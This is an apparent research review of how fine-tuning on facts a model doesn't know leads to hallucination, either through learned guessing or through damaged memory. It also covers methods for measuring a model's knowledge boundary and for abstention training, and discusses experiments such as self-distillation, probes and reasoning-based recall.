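Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model that already abstains on some questions, one on facts it knows and the other on facts it doesn't, then comparing how often each copy answers questions it can't get right. Without such a test, the evidence that training on unknown facts damages recall is much stronger than the evidence that it teaches a model to fabricate.

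### The InstructGPT objection

One reader of Goldberg's note, posting as eminorhan, thought published results already contradicted the whole argument. The InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, includes a chart in which SFT models hallucinate less than the base model and less than the models that also had reinforcement learning. OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives the hallucination rates as 41.4 percent for GPT-3, 7.8 percent after SFT and 17.2 percent for InstructGPT.

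In the chart, however, Ouyang and colleagues counted a hallucination when a model made up information on a "closed-domain" task, such as summarising a supplied article, where the response should contain only what is in the input. Goldberg's argument left such tasks out because a model can do them well without recalling any facts. The chart shows that SFT taught GPT-3 to keep to a supplied text, but it doesn't test whether labels beyond the model's knowledge cause errors.

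The same paper has a more relevant result from TruthfulQA, which the models answered without a supplied text. For the largest model, with the standard question-and-answer prompt, SFT raised the share of true answers from 28.4 to 51.5 percent, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 25.1 to 27.1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from answers that were true but uninformative.

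This result counts against the claim that SFT always makes models more willing to guess, because here it made the model more cautious. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors, so it provides little evidence about obscure facts. Ouyang and colleagues also did not compare labels inside and outside GPT-3's knowledge.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can't show whether training on facts it lacks increases its errors, because SFT also teaches the model how to respond to questions. In the controlled experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, the model answered 20.1 percent of questions correctly when prompted without fine-tuning. Training on obscure subjects raised this to 37.4 percent, still 7 points below the result of training on well-known subjects.

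## Why the errors appear: learned guessing or damaged memory

Training on unknown facts makes a model less accurate, and the right remedy depends on why. If the model has learned to guess, the labels taught it to, and different labels could teach it to abstain. If the new facts have disturbed older ones in the weights, the developer can keep the labels but needs a training method that protects the older facts.

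Careful experiments support both explanations. The results seem to contradict each other, but the researchers tested their models on different kinds of question.

### The blind guess

When a model fine-tunes on a familiar question, it can lower its loss by connecting the question with something it has stored. An unfamiliar question offers no such connection. But as Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, point out, the model can still lower its loss by learning what the labels on unfamiliar questions tend to be. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess". It is the single distribution over answers, the same for every question, that minimises the total loss on the unfamiliar examples:

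$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\, \in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the label of example $i$. In SFT, the loss on unfamiliar examples is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of their labels. Suppose half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are labelled B and half C. A model that spreads its guess evenly over four letters has an average loss of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, while one that splits it evenly between B and C has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a model that guesses B or C on unfamiliar questions.

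Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess for any unfamiliar question, including ones outside the training set. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, counting a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 0.7. In one training set, the labels were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the labels for familiar questions were spread evenly, but every unfamiliar question was labelled B or C.

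Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread across the letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D.

They also fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and varied only the labels. They counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. The first model, trained only on correct answers, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second, trained to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples, increasingly abstained instead. The third had the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen examples, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

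Like the imitator in the example of 100 questions, the last model learned how often to abstain but not which questions to abstain on. The comparison is strong evidence for the base-model standard, because it shows that abstentions help only on questions the model itself can't answer.

These experiments show that the labels on unfamiliar examples determine what kind of wrong answer a model gives. Kang and colleagues didn't train a model on familiar examples alone for comparison, so the experiments don't show that unfamiliar examples make wrong answers more common.

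### When a reward makes guessing worthwhile

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and compared two rewards for abstaining, −3 and 0. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected reward for answering is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

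When abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only if $5p - 3 > 0$, so the break-even probability is 0.6. When abstaining scores −3, answering is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a random choice among four options scores $5 \times 0.25 - 3 = -1.75$ on average, which is worse than 0 but better than −3.

As this calculation predicts, models that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, while those that lost nothing increasingly abstained. SFT had already taught all of them to abstain on 40 or 50 percent of questions, so a badly chosen reward can undo abstention training. A developer can also change the break-even probability, for instance lowering it to 0.4 by giving −1 for an abstention.

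Reward models also make blind guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the model learned to rate unfamiliar answers in general as correct, and if they were all wrong, it learned to rate them as wrong.

This matters for longer answers, where checking every claim during training is slow and expensive. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5, a stronger model, and another on text by Llama 2 7B, the model they were training. An automated fact-checker scored both sets of text. GPT-3.5 often states facts that Llama hasn't learned, so a reward model built on Llama can learn from them to give high scores to claims it can't verify. When Llama writes about something it hasn't learned, most of its claims are false, so the reward model learns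 to give such claims low scores.

After SFT, 47 percent of the facts in the final model's biographies were true. The share was 53 percent after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text, and 64 percent with one trained on Llama's own text. For plot summaries, the figures were 45, 54 and 80 percent. The scores were meant to be accurate for both reward models, so the improvement from the first to the second came from matching the reward model's training text to what Llama knew.

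### Forgetting depends on the names

Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that the errors come from damaged memory. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on facts such as which country a place is in, 8,000 of which it reliably knew and 8,000 of which it didn't. They tested it on other facts of the same kinds that the base model also reliably knew. Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93 percent while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96 percent. With two larger models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the gap between the two kinds of training was 11 to 12 points.

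Accuracy fell more on facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had known less securely, from about 64 to 43 percent. The pattern reversed for the weakest facts, which the model had produced only in occasional samples. Training on known facts alone cut accuracy on these from about 16 to 5 percent, while mixing in unknown facts left it at about 14 percent. Restricting labels to the facts a model knows best can therefore make the facts it knows least well harder to retrieve.

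To find the cause, the researchers invented places and assigned them to countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by between 0 and 4 points, however many there were. Using invented or random country names as the answers made almost no difference.

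They also made intermediate versions by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the base model's representations of the invented places and of real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts (points) |
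|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more an invented place resembled a real city inside the base model, the more the model forgot.

### Why similar names would interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network could store facts. Each subject has a key, a list of numbers representing it, and the memory uses the key to compute a score for every possible answer. The model answers a question about Milan with the country that has the highest score.

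All the facts share the same weights, so changing the scores for one key also changes them for similar keys. If the keys have length 1, training on "Bergadena is in Greece" has this effect on Milan:

$$\Delta\,\text{score}_{\text{Milan}}(\text{Greece}) = \Delta\,\text{score}_{\text{Bergadena}}(\text{Greece}) \times \text{overlap}(\text{Bergadena}, \text{Milan})$$

If training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2 and the overlap is 0.5, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1. Italy probably still scores highest after one such change. But thousands of new facts raise and lower many countries' scores, and eventually a wrong country may overtake Italy. The risk rises with $S$, the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with Milan. It is lower when Italy's original lead is larger, which would explain why accuracy fell more on the less secure facts.

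The account gives the right order for the four kinds of name, but its overlap can't simply be the similarity in the table. A million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 would give an $S$ of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places can give at most 10,000, because no overlap exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused far more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with about 10 for the name-like places. Perhaps much of the measured similarity comes from something that nearly all names share and that causes little lasting harm. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative.

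### Training methods that protect old facts

If the damage comes from the way new facts enter the weights, a developer could prevent it without changing any labels. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a snapshot. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, with an extra penalty for departing from the snapshot's predictions:

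$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{snapshot}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the snapshot's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the penalty discourages it from changing its other predictions.

They also tried training only some of the weights. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward layers hold much of the factual knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at the end of training.

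| Training | Unknown facts in the training set | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting while barely reducing learning. Training only the attention layers also preserved old facts, but only because the model learned practically nothing new. That method suits a developer who wants to teach a format and doesn't need the model to learn the facts in the labels. In the larger models, training all the attention weights no longer preserved old facts, and the researchers had to train only one part of the attention mechanism.

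Penalising changes to the weights instead of the predictions worked much less well. Using a LoRA was little better, with held-out accuracy at 83.4 percent at best. The self-distillation penalty was about as effective when it covered only the snapshot's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but it had no effect when it covered 76 random tokens. The model's ranking of plausible answers therefore seems to be what needs protecting.

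The methods also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples. They used a second model to judge how often the fine-tuned model's responses were better than the reference answers.

| Training | Responses preferred (%) | Held-out facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8 | 82.0 |
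| Ordinary SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

These differences are small for a test of 229 facts. Ordinary SFT finished about six correct answers below the base model, although it had been 17 higher at its best point during training. The preference scores come from 200 instructions and vary by a point or two between runs, so self-distillation's lead in those scores means little. The Alpaca results suggest that forgetting is a real but modest problem in ordinary instruction data.

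### Answering from the wording of the question

A habit of guessing should affect only questions the model can't answer. But *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism that could spread this habit to questions the model could answer before.

The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They further pretrained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on facts about 2,000 of them, leaving the other 1,000 unknown to the model. They fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the known people and tested it on the other half. They then replaced all the training questions on one attribute with questions about unknown people.

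Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. For universities, it fell from 44 to 18 percent, even though the model had learned the universities of everyone in the test. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by a few points at most, and accuracy on real-world questions fell from 20 percent to between 14 and 18 percent. Models of up to 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

The damage depended heavily on whether any known examples of the attribute remained in the training data. With some left in, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated. Removing them all made even a few unknown examples seriously harmful. This makes sense if training teaches the model where to look for the answer. When every training question about universities is about a person the model doesn't know, the name doesn't help it find the answer, so training does little to reinforce its use of the name.

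Dang and colleagues measured how much attention the model paid to the person's name as it began to state the fact. Attention to the name fell along with accuracy, which suggests that the model relied more on the rest of the question. It would then answer "Which university did Darreus Hsiao graduate from?" with a plausible university instead of his. Ghosal and colleagues had already derived a similar effect mathematically, in which training on obscure facts moves attention from the subject to the words that express the relation, affecting every fact with the same relation.

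To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original values. Accuracy improved on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the name fell further than before, so it can't be the whole explanation. Kaplan and colleagues' results are another reason for doubt, because training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training everything. (Attention can still shift when its weights are frozen, because its inputs change.)

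The errors spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year was an odd number, then varied the test questions. Accuracy fell by 26 percent on the original task. It fell by 17 to 19 percent on similarly worded questions, including those where a small change, such as replacing "odd" with "even", altered the meaning. On questions with different wording it fell by only 6 to 7 percent, even when the meaning was the same. A habit triggered by the form of a question would spread like this. Such a habit may also partly explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw accuracy fall on relations that were absent from training.

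### Lost facts and facts out of reach

Dang and colleagues also found that much of the loss was easy to reverse. They trained a model on unknown facts of all four types, then on known facts, which made up the last 20 percent of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was higher than that of a model trained on the same data shuffled together. The people in the test didn't appear in the final stage, so the model must have kept the facts about them.

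Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that doesn't reflect lost knowledge. Sometimes the cause is the format of the answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and saw its score on TriviaQA fall from 65 to 44 percent. When they turned a sample of the trivia questions into multiple choice, the model did about as well as before. Of 300 answers it had apparently lost, 77 percent were failures of format or length, and adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90 percent of the 300. Format is a less likely explanation for Kaplan and colleagues' results, because their training and test questions had the same form.

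Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found both temporary and lasting losses in the same model. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on invented people, each paired at random with real companies, cities, countries and languages. None of the new answers overlapped with the answers to the old facts they were tracking. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

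They explain the collapse by what the new facts have in common. Early in training, every example pushes the model towards the new set of answers. Because questions share a lot of structure, this push also moves the model's representations of old facts in the same direction, and the new answers replace the old ones. Once the model has learned the individual facts, the common push starts to interfere, and training reverses it. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each new fact, which accumulate.

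To check this, Palit and colleagues removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size did nothing. It also worked when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, a case in which recall had never recovered by itself.

The common push resembles Kang and colleagues' blind guess, since it favours typical answers over any particular one and appears before the model has learned the individual facts. The slow decline resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe. The same training run may therefore both teach the model to guess and damage its memory. But Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, and they didn't test whether the common push makes it invent answers when it never knew the correct ones.

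### Do the explanations conflict?

Kaplan and colleagues present their results as evidence against a purely behavioural explanation, which they attribute to Schulman among others. On this explanation, training on unknown facts simply teaches the model to answer regardless of what it knows. They argue that training with name-like or random place names should then have done similar harm, because the model saw equally many unknown facts in both cases.

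That argument works against a habit of guessing at everything, but not against the habit Kang and colleagues found, in which models guessed on unfamiliar questions and still answered familiar ones correctly. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the base model had known well, so a model that guesses only on unfamiliar questions would pass their test perfectly, however many of those answers it made up.

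The random identifiers may also have acted as a signal. "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks unlike anything in an ordinary question, so a model could learn to guess only when it sees such a string, and not when asked about Milan. Bergadena and Milan have no such obvious difference. The intermediate names also fit this explanation, because a name with more random pieces gives a clearer signal. A guessing habit tied to the look of the name would therefore produce the same ranking as interference between memories.

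Guessing alone doesn't explain why a model would get Milan wrong after reliably getting it right. Either training has altered the stored fact, or the model no longer uses the name to find it. Kaplan and colleagues found that the representations of held-out places moved about twice as far during training on name-like places as during training on random identifiers. But damaged memory can't explain why Kang and colleagues' models abstained selectively when unfamiliar questions were labelled "I don't know", and indiscriminately when those labels were assigned at random.

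The success of self-distillation doesn't show whether the errors come from learned guessing or damaged memory. Its penalty keeps the model close to a snapshot that wasn't trained on unknown facts, which could limit either a new habit of guessing or interference. Kaplan and colleagues didn't report how their models responded to questions whose answers they had never learned.

For now, a developer has reason to treat the two failures separately. Self-distillation protects known facts, but no one has shown that it teaches a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Changing the labels can teach this. When Becker and colleagues removed claims that the base model couldn't recall, refusals to write a biography rose from 4 to 252 out of 500, mostly for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up.

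### An experiment that could separate them

A decisive experiment would change what a model can store without changing what it can guess. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same realistic-sounding place names, keeping each place's country fixed for one copy and reshuffling the countries among the places after every epoch for the other. The second copy could never learn which country a place such as Bergadena is in, but its best guess without that knowledge would be the same as the first copy's. Both copies should start from a model that already abstains on some questions, so that fabrication can increase.

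| Explanation | Countries stay fixed | Countries reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Learned guessing | More invented answers about unfamiliar places | A similar increase |
| Damaged memory | More errors about familiar places | A much smaller increase |

Reshuffled labels would still disturb the weights somewhat, so a small loss on familiar places would be weak evidence. If both predictions in the first column came true, and the errors about familiar places nearly disappeared with reshuffling, each explanation would be right about a different question.

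To test whether random identifiers act as a signal, researchers could train the same starting model on them, then ask it about new identifiers and about real places it doesn't know. If it guessed at the identifiers but still abstained on the real places, the habit of guessing would be tied to how the identifiers look. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison would then provide little evidence about guessing. If the model now got familiar places wrong, the researchers could add worked examples to the prompt or remove the largest component of the weight changes, and see whether the old answers came back.

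## Can a model's knowledge be measured well enough to label against it?

To label data against a base model's knowledge, a developer has to decide which facts the model knows, and there is no independent record to check those decisions against. Gekhman and colleagues call measuring this knowledge an open problem for that reason. The available tests are all indirect, and they differ in the resources they require and the errors they produce.

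### Repeated sampling

The simplest test is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks each token, and look for the correct answer. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ samples all miss is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a model answers Schulman's question correctly one time in five. A developer who takes four samples has a $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ chance of seeing only wrong answers and marking the title unknown. With sixteen samples, the chance falls to $0.8^{16} \approx 3\%$. The table gives the same calculation for facts that the model recalls more or less often.

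| Correct answers | All 4 samples miss | All 16 miss | All 170 miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 41% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 81% | 44% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 85% | 18% |

The last column uses the 170 answers per question that Gekhman and colleagues collected. A developer who needs only one correct answer can stop sampling when it appears. Well-known facts therefore take few answers to test, while unknown facts take many, because only a long run of wrong answers can establish that the model doesn't know them.

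In practice, sampled answers aren't independent, because the worked examples in a prompt influence every answer drawn from it. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than their ten sets of examples to classify questions, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the test questions classified as unknown, which suggests that more of them had been misclassified.

Extra samples also give the model more chances to guess correctly. If a question has ten plausible answers and the model picks among them at random, sixteen samples will include the right one 81 percent of the time. PaLM's answers about Scott McGrew's occupation included the correct one, journalist, but also film director, actor and musician, so the model may have been guessing common occupations. A developer can require a minimum share of correct answers instead of just one, but will then reject more facts that the model recalls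 only occasionally.

### Asking in different words

Repeating one question can't show whether the model's answer depends on the question's wording. Becker and colleagues asked the base model five questions about each claim and sampled two answers to each question. They counted the claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. Using several questions also protects against a single question that gives the answer away.

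*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, in which a model knows a fact only if it answers each of four questions correctly in more than half of its gradable responses. Two of the questions follow the direction of the source text and two reverse it. For example, one asks where Oasis played their first gig, and another asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

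The same fact could easily count as unknown under Calderon and colleagues' rule and known under the lenient one in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*. If a model has an independent 80 percent chance of passing each of four questions, it will pass all four 41 percent of the time and at least one 99.8 percent of the time.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that closely followed the source's wording and more natural versions. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 could answer the forward question for 83 percent of the facts it had stored and the reverse question for 74 percent. A developer may therefore learn more by reversing a question than by paraphrasing it, although a paraphrase could still change the result for an individual fact.

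### Asking the model about itself

Another approach is to ask the model to judge an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true", which they call P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often stayed near 50 percent, but it improved with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped.

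P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true, was designed for answers that the model itself had written. To test a label, a developer can propose the correct answer instead, but a model may recognise an answer that it would never produce. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on PaLM and compared it with repeated sampling. When both methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions marked by P(True), so repeated sampling had identified unknown facts more accurately.

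Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they could answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The trained model needs only one pass to score a new question.

They measured these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Random guessing would give 0.5. After training on trivia, a 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task that asks for the last word of a passage. Training on that task and others raised its score on the last-word task to 0.85. A developer whose prompts vary would therefore need to train on a varied set of questions.

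Such a model might learn which questions are hard in general instead of which ones it can answer. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's, but the effect was small. This is a problem for labelling, because labels based on the base model's knowledge differ from labels based on general difficulty only where models know different things.

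### Token probabilities and activations

A cheaper test uses the probability that the model gives to the label itself. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$, this is

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

UNIT applies a related measure of confidence to each claim in a long answer and removes those that score too low. It doesn't need repeated sampling, but Becker and colleagues note that the score depends on how a claim is phrased and where it appears. A true answer can therefore look unknown if it uses words the model wouldn't choose.

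A probe uses the model's internal activations instead. It is usually a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the answer is correct. Running a trained probe takes little compute, but the method requires access to the model's internals and a set of examples already labelled as correct or incorrect.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give an example where the tests disagree. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

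| Answer | Correct? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The model would usually answer "BMW". When asked to judge the answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be true. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

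### Facts that models hold but don't state

To measure how common such cases are, *Inside-Out* defines knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The Volvo example has eight such pairs. The correct answer scores higher in three of them by token probability, in five by P(True) and in all eight by the probe.

The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it hadn't appeared. The probe was trained on other facts, so it couldn't have learned the test answers from its training. On average, it detected 40 percent more knowledge than the best score based on the model's outputs did. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

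For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. Finding these facts through more sampling would take too much compute to be practical. However, the ranking shows only that the activations distinguish the correct answer from the wrong answers the model happened to produce, not that fine-tuning could get the model to state it.

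The PaLM experiment gives some reason to doubt that ordinary SFT can bring out hidden knowledge. After fine-tuning on different kinds of facts, the model still answered at most 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions correctly, so if it held many of those answers in hidden form, most stayed hidden. For a model that answers immediately, repeated sampling may therefore be a better guide than a probe to which labels it can learn to produce, even if the probe detects more knowledge.

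Calderon and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge without using activations, so they could test commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared. If the model could complete the statement, or answer a question placed after that text, they counted the fact as stored. They then tested whether the model could recall the fact without the article.

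GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited pages and could recall 63 percent of those. It had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-visited pages and could recall 85 percent of those.

The article's text may have helped the models guess some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable ones. In multiple-choice tests, the researchers found reverse questions no harder than forward ones, which supports their explanation. The models could recognise the answer but had trouble producing it.

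Testing one commercial model cost about $500, or 23 cents per fact. At that rate, testing a fine-tuning set with 100,000 claims would cost about $23,000 for each base model. Fewer questions or samples would reduce the cost.

### Reasoning changes what a model can recall

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps even with factual questions that don't require any working out. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason could use reasoning to recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. With reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall only 11 to 12 percent of all the facts.

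Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using up to 100 samples per question. The advantage from reasoning often widened as the number of samples grew, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning only made the models' usual answers more consistent. On one set of difficult questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once.

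Part of the benefit comes simply from more computation before the answer. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single copy of the phrase helped less, and very long repetitions became counterproductive.

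Recalling related facts also helps. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts it had recalled, leaving out the statement that revealed the answer. It still answered correctly, but filler text of similar length didn't lead it to the correct answer.

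This kind of recall can go wrong if the intermediate facts are false. On the harder set, 41 percent of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26 percent when at least one was false. Differences in question difficulty explain part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

A model's knowledge boundary depends on how it will answer. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall. Developers usually apply such training after SFT, so the finished model may be able to recall facts that the base model couldn't when they labelled the data.

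### What a wrong label does

If a developer marks a fact unknown by mistake and changes its label to "I don't know", training teaches the model to give that answer about a fact it can recall. If a fact is marked unknown only when every sampled answer is wrong, then out of 1,000 facts that a model recalls one time in five, about 410 would get this label with four samples each, and about 28 with sixteen.

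More samples won't help if the model is tested with reasoning and deployed without it, or the reverse. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could recall 10 to 20 percent of facts only with reasoning. A developer who tested such a model without reasoning would label all of those facts "I don't know", and might teach the model to give up before trying to recall them. If the developer instead tested with reasoning and deployed the model without it, some labels would be answers the model can't recall.

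Dropping a doubtful example is safer than relabelling it, because a mistake then costs only one useful example.

### Borderline facts

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, apply this idea to abstention training. They trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly. The probe separates known from unknown questions with a boundary in the space of activations. If $\mathbf{x}$ stands for the activations, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ for the probe's learned weights, a question's distance from this boundary is

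$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

The probe was reliable far from the boundary, but its AUROC fell below 0.6 on the tenth of questions closest to it. An and colleagues therefore fine-tuned only on the 25 percent of examples farthest from the boundary. They labelled questions on the known side with true answers and those on the other side with "I don't know". They scored each model out of 100 for how well it balanced answering questions it knew with abstaining on the rest.

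| Training examples for Qwen3-8B | Trivia questions | Search-engine questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled from a single answer, no filtering | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only questions where ten samples were all right or all wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Nearest 25% to the boundary | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Farthest 25% from the boundary | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Farthest 6.25% from the boundary | 68.1 | 52.6 |

Removing borderline cases helped by only 2 to 3 points. Sampling ten times and keeping the unanimous cases achieved nearly half that gain without access to activations. Very strict filtering left too little training data. An and colleagues also found that a larger share of answers in the training set led to more correct answers and more wrong ones, so filtering doesn't remove the trade-off between fabrication and over-refusal.

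Their result seems to conflict with the PaLM experiment, in which the best facts to train on were those the model recalled only some of the time, but that experiment kept the true answers for those facts. It would be reasonable to write "I don't know" only for facts that the model clearly lacks and keep the true answer for borderline ones. An and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Whether deployed models refuse the right questions

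Developers also need to know whether a finished model abstains on the questions it would get wrong. Counting refusals can't show this, since a model could refuse at random. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask each question once with refusal allowed, then require the model to answer the ones it refused. They use the results to estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

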